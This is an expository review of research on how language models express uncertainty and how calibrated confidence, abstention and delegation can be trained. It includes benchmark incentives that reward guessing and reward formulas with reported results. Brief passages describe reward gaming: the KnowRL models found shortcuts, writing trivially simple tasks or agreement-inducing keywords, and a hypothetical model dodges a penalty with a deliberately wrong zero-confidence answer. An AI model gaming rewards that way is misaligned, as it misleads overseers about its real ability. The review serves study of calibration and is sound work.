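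Specific caveats may still be useful even though highlighting failed. The colours marked improbable words, and a low token probability can reflect the wording rather than doubt about the answer. Participants who saw the highlighting rated the advice less accurate and less helpful than the control group did. They also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

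*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports a small exploratory study of disclaimer placement. The 52 participants read short passages about finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top, or with no disclaimer. Placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. This rating may be a poor measure, because people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for people who saw it in bold. A few comments suggested that a disclaimer made the AI seem more honest and therefore more trustworthy, but the study doesn't establish the overconfidence that its full title claims.

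### Too little hedging and too much

Readers can barely judge fluent answers that have too little hedging, but too much hedging makes them reject good answers. If people rely on an answer introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4 per cent of the time, and half of such answers are right, then the hedge leads them to reject about as many right answers as wrong ones.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the stakes. Suppose using a right answer gains the reader 1 unit and using a wrong one costs k units. If the chance of error is e, using the answer is worth

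(1 − e) − k × e

on average. This is negative when e is above 1 / (1 + k). In a pub quiz, where k might be 1, a reader who can't check should discard an answer only if it is more likely wrong than right. For a drug dose, where k might be 20, the threshold is about 5 per cent. A strong hedge that suits the dose would therefore be far too strong for the quiz, even if the model were equally unsure of both.

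Readers can't make this choice well from a phrase such as "I'm not sure", because they can't tell whether it means a 10 or a 60 per cent chance of error. A caveat that applies only to the exact year, like the earlier one about the bridge, is easier to act on.

The jar experiment gives some evidence that highlighting can make people doubt good advice too much. Bo and colleagues looked at cases where the model's estimate would have improved the participant's own. The share of participants who adopted the estimate almost completely fell from 47 per cent without highlighting to 30 per cent with it. Some of the others still moved part of the way towards the estimate, so the harm was smaller than these figures suggest.

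Making a model express more doubt about every answer would not show readers which answers are wrong, because models tend to be overconfident on hard tasks but underconfident on the easiest ones, as *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports.

Sources may reduce the conflict, because they give readers something to check. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, people relied less on wrong answers when they came with sources. They also relied less on them when the explanation contradicted itself, which suggests that readers can use a visible flaw to judge an answer even when the model expresses no doubt.

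## Can training make a model's account of its limits accurate?

Developers can try to train a model to express doubt mainly about its wrong answers. Much ordinary training discourages this because it rewards right answers and gives no credit for admitting doubt.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models are scored like students on an exam where a blank answer earns no marks, so guessing can only help. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam, nine have a main score that counts each answer only as right or wrong. On such a benchmark, a model that always guesses will tend to score higher than an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. Developers also use right-or-wrong scoring as a reward in reinforcement learning, so training can directly reinforce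 guessing.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with the penalty | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.8 | Abstain |
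| 60% | 0.60 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.6 | Answer |

With no penalty, answering beats abstaining even at 30 per cent. With the penalty, it pays only above 75 per cent. In general, a penalty of t / (1 − t) makes t the threshold. A penalty of 1, which AA-Omniscience uses, gives a threshold of 50 per cent, and a penalty of 9 gives 90 per cent. (For 75 per cent, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

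Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state the threshold in the instructions for each question. If the threshold is hidden, larger penalties favor models that abstain more often, and developers will disagree about which penalty is fair. If it is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. Testers could then ask the same questions with different thresholds and see whether the model adjusts correctly. When Google DeepMind researchers tried something similar, GPT-4o followed the stated thresholds only loosely.

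Access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model whose search finds nothing still scores better by guessing. But a developer can penalize wrong answers in its own training even if public benchmarks reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, which could do this.

### Errors that come from pretraining

Some false statements have a statistical cause that arises in pretraining, before any benchmark is used. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derive a minimum rate of false statements for pretrained models that holds even if every sentence in the training data is true. This minimum applies to facts that a model can't work out from a rule, such as birthdays.

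Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, implies that about 20 per cent of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the corpus doesn't give. Pretraining pushes a model to match the statistics of its training text, so about 20 per cent of the birthdays it writes should also be for such people. The corpus contains no clue to those dates, and only one of the 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

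In simplified form, the bound is

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections are small when the corpus is large and there are many more possible false statements than true ones.

The bound doesn't explain everything a model makes up. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to invent references, because published articles usually appear in many places online. They suggest other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. The bound also doesn't give a usable forecast. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports that attempts to turn it into an exact equation gave very different coefficients for different models and data.

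"Calibrated" in the paper's title means that the model produces pieces of information about as often as they occur in natural text, not that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that declines to give an obscure birthday makes no false statement, but it imitates its training text less well, because people rarely write "I don't know" there. The miscalibration term becomes large, so the bound no longer requires any errors.

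Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model doesn't have to hallucinate. Their trivial example is a program that answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training can move a model towards saying "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, if the reward doesn't favor guessing.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A stated probability is more useful than a choice between answering and abstaining, because readers can apply their own threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to give one by using the reward

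reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score from ConfidenceBench, which is best on average when the model states its true chance of being right. If that chance is p, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The first term rises with p, so the model also earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, stating 60 per cent confidence earns an average reward of 0.36, stating 90 per cent earns 0.27 and stating 100 per cent earns 0.20. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.60 in all three cases.

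If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and y instead of the squared difference, it would teach overconfidence. The average penalty in this example would be 0.6 − 0.2q, which is lowest when the model states 100 per cent confidence. The squared penalty also needs the reward for correctness, because a model trained on the penalty alone could avoid it by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

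Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that each require facts from two paragraphs. They included irrelevant text with every question, and supplied both of the needed paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, then analysed its uncertainty and stated a confidence. The researchers also tested it on six other sets of questions about trivia, maths, science and common sense.

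| Version of the model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Rewarded for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

Rewarding only correctness left the model's confidence no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it worsened calibration on the other sets. This supports the argument about incentives. The combined reward hardly reduced accuracy.

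The last row also helps show that the model had learned to rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct, and that this ranking held up on unfamiliar questions better than the percentages it stated. Its AUROC was well above 0.5, the score it would get by stating 60 per cent for every answer, and barely changed on unfamiliar questions, but its ECE grew from 3 points to 21. When the researchers trained on maths instead, the ECE went from 10 points on maths to 25 elsewhere, and the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60. A developer could correct the percentages for a new kind of question by checking a sample of answers, but only if it knew that the questions had changed.

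Damani and colleagues trained a second model to read the first one's solutions and predict whether they were right. On maths, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the first model's stated confidence. On unfamiliar questions in other subjects, it did worse than the stated confidence, scoring 0.55 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that a model judging its own answers can draw on the same internal activity that produced them. The analysis of uncertainty that it writes first may also help, although most of the improvement in calibration remained when they told the model to skip that step.

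*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on factual questions. The reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the same formula written differently. Accuracy rose only from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent, while the ECE fell from 38.3 to 4.9 points and a separate measure of overconfidence fell from 0.523 to 0.045. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70 per cent confidence fell from 88.6 to 3.9 per cent.

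A model that stated 36 per cent confidence in every answer would also do very well on these measures, but its Brier score would be about 0.23. The trained model scored 0.166, so its confidence must have varied with correctness. Some of that variation could come from recognizing which datasets were harder.

### Expressing doubt before the answer

A confidence figure at the end comes too late to change the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained a model to write a marker, the word "uncertain", whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned 0 with the marker and lost 2 without it. Under these rewards, the marker pays when

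3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p)

which means when the chance of being right is below about 57 per cent.

Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers whose reasoning contained the marker rose from 38 to 59 per cent after training. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7 to 28.5 per cent, but better formatting probably explains part of the gain. The scoring relied on a final line giving the answer, which the model supplied in 59 per cent of responses before training and in nearly all afterwards.

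The researchers then used the marker and a probe of the model's internal activity to decide when the system should search for more information. The trained system triggered a search for 576 of its 653 wrong answers, while the original did so for 128 of its 848. Catching an error this early, such as a wrong opening date for a bridge, gives the system a chance to correct it.

### Why low confidence is hard to teach

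Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model already produces, so a model that almost never states low confidence gets few chances to learn when low confidence is right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three open models stated less than 50 per cent confidence in fewer than 5 per cent of their responses to a set of maths problems. The models mostly stated high confidence even when their answers were wrong.

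Wang and colleagues trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise. The model shifted between a few common confidence values, which made its confidence more accurate on average but did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Its success rate was 39.1 per cent lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

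They explain this by treating the choice of a confidence value as a choice among options. The training signal for each option is

probability of choosing it × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right, and the model states 95 per cent confidence 99 times out of 100 and 30 per cent once. The training signal favoring 30 per cent is then about 25 times weaker than if the model stated each value half the time.

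The AUROC did rise in Damani and colleagues' experiments. They started from a pretrained model without post-training, so its confidence may have been less fixed. However, the models and questions also differed in other ways.

A model trained to imitate examples does not first have to try low confidence on its own, but the examples must include low confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli reports an attempt that failed because too few of the examples did. He had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and set a target confidence for each question based on how many of the ten answers were right. To avoid teaching the model false answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was right. Nearly all the remaining targets were close to 95 per cent, so the model learned to state 95 per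 cent regardless of the question.

Cacioli registered the method and success criteria in advance, and the result was clearly negative. The AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy from 57.2 to 49.6 per cent.

He then restored the other 893 questions and trained the model again. On new questions, the AUROC reached 0.774. A control trained with the same targets shuffled among the questions scored 0.501, so the improvement came from matching confidence to the right questions. But the model nearly always gave a confidence of either 5 or 95 per cent. Its answers were right 22 per cent of the time at the lower value and 77 per cent at the higher, so both values were about 17 points too extreme. Accuracy was still only 49.7 per cent. Cacioli treats this second result as exploratory because he changed the method after the first one failed.

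A method from Wang and colleagues, called CalibSFT, deals with both problems. Before reinforcement learning, they sample 50 responses to each question and give each response the target

target = ½ × (share of the 50 responses that are right) + ½ × y

If 30 of the 50 responses are right, each right response gets a target confidence of 80 per cent and each wrong one gets 30 per cent. Across all 50, the targets average 60 per cent, the true success rate. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model is trained on low confidence as often as high. For wrong responses, they train only the confidence, not the reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat the mistake. They report that this preparation improved calibration and discrimination for five reward methods across 16 benchmarks, while accuracy stayed similar.

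### Rewarding agreement

The methods above all need questions with known answers. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) instead has a model invent tasks and judge eight times whether it could do each one. The reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority.

This rewards consistency rather than accuracy. A model that judged every task feasible would get the full reward regardless of its real ability. The models in the study found shortcuts, such as writing very simple tasks or using keywords that made agreement likely, and the researchers had to filter those tasks out.

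On an outside test called SelfAware, the reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56 to 63 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 62 to 68 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. But SelfAware tests whether a model can recognize questions that have no answer, and a model could improve at that without learning which answerable questions it would get wrong.

### Training changes the model being described

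The training that produces a model's account of itself can also make that account outdated. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger model, much as in Ackerman's Delegate Game. To determine the right decisions, they had each model attempt every question five times before this training. They counted a model as able to solve a maths problem if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

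The simplest training method taught models to output the right decision and nothing else. Models trained this way kept, on average, only 34 per cent of their original performance in maths and 20 per cent in science. In one case that the researchers followed closely, the model's decisions increasingly matched its original abilities while its actual abilities declined, so it was learning to describe its former abilities rather than its current ones.

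Reinforcement learning avoided this. The model wrote a short rationale and a decision, and earned a reward when the decision was right. It kept about 100 per cent of its original ability to solve problems. Yang and colleagues also found that the model's measured ability changed on 4.5 per cent of individual maths and coding questions, less than the 5.4 per cent they would expect from random variation between attempts.

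They tested each trained model again and scored its decisions against its new abilities. Their measure, macro F1, gives equal weight to the two kinds of decision and equals 1 if all are right. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.80 in maths and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. Reinforcement learning usually gave the best scores, but imitating written rationales did slightly better in science for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

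Blandfort and Pawar found the same difficulty with other kinds of behavior. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behavior could improve its predictions about that behavior, but it also changed the behavior, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training. The gains also didn't transfer broadly to other behaviors, so a developer couldn't train a model on a few behaviors and expect accurate reports about the rest.

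### Self-knowledge or knowledge of hard questions?

Even when a model's decisions match its current abilities, it may only have learned which questions are generally hard. The maths questions in Yang and colleagues' study came from three benchmarks, ranging from school problems to problems from a difficult competition. A model could decide fairly well just by recognizing which benchmark a question came from.

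To measure this, the researchers shuffled each model's decisions about whether to delegate among questions from the same benchmark. The real decisions scored 3.4 to 9.6 points higher than the shuffled ones, so the models distinguished between questions within a benchmark. But training raised the scores of the four Qwen3 models by 24 to 29 points. More than half of that improvement could therefore have come from learning how often to delegate on each benchmark.

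The training also carried over to a new subject. Versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B trained only on maths or science made better decisions about whether to attempt or delegate 722 programming problems. The best score rose from 0.36 to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.41 to 0.63 for Qwen3-4B. Some of this gain came from learning to delegate at all, because the untrained models had attempted every problem themselves.

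Yang and colleagues then compared the decisions with the results of another model, OLMoE-1B-7B, on the same programming problems. If the Qwen models had learned only which problems are hard in general, their decisions should have correlated about equally with both models' success rates. After the researchers controlled for OLMoE's results, the decisions still correlated with the Qwen model's own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32. When they controlled for the Qwen model's success rate instead, the correlation with OLMoE's was only 0.04 to 0.09.

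This is some evidence of self-knowledge, beyond what calibration figures can show. However, a single model is a poor measure of how hard a problem is for language models in general. Problems that are hard for most models but easy for OLMoE would make the decisions look more specific to Qwen than they are. A stricter test would compare the decisions with the average of many models, as Blandfort and Pawar did for untrained self-reports.

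A small model's decisions about which questions to pass to a larger one can be useful either way. On maths, Qwen3-4B alone got 69 per cent of questions right, and the much larger Qwen3-235B got 86 per cent. When Qwen3-4B chose which questions to pass on, the pair got 80 per cent right, compared with 72 per cent when the same number were chosen at random.
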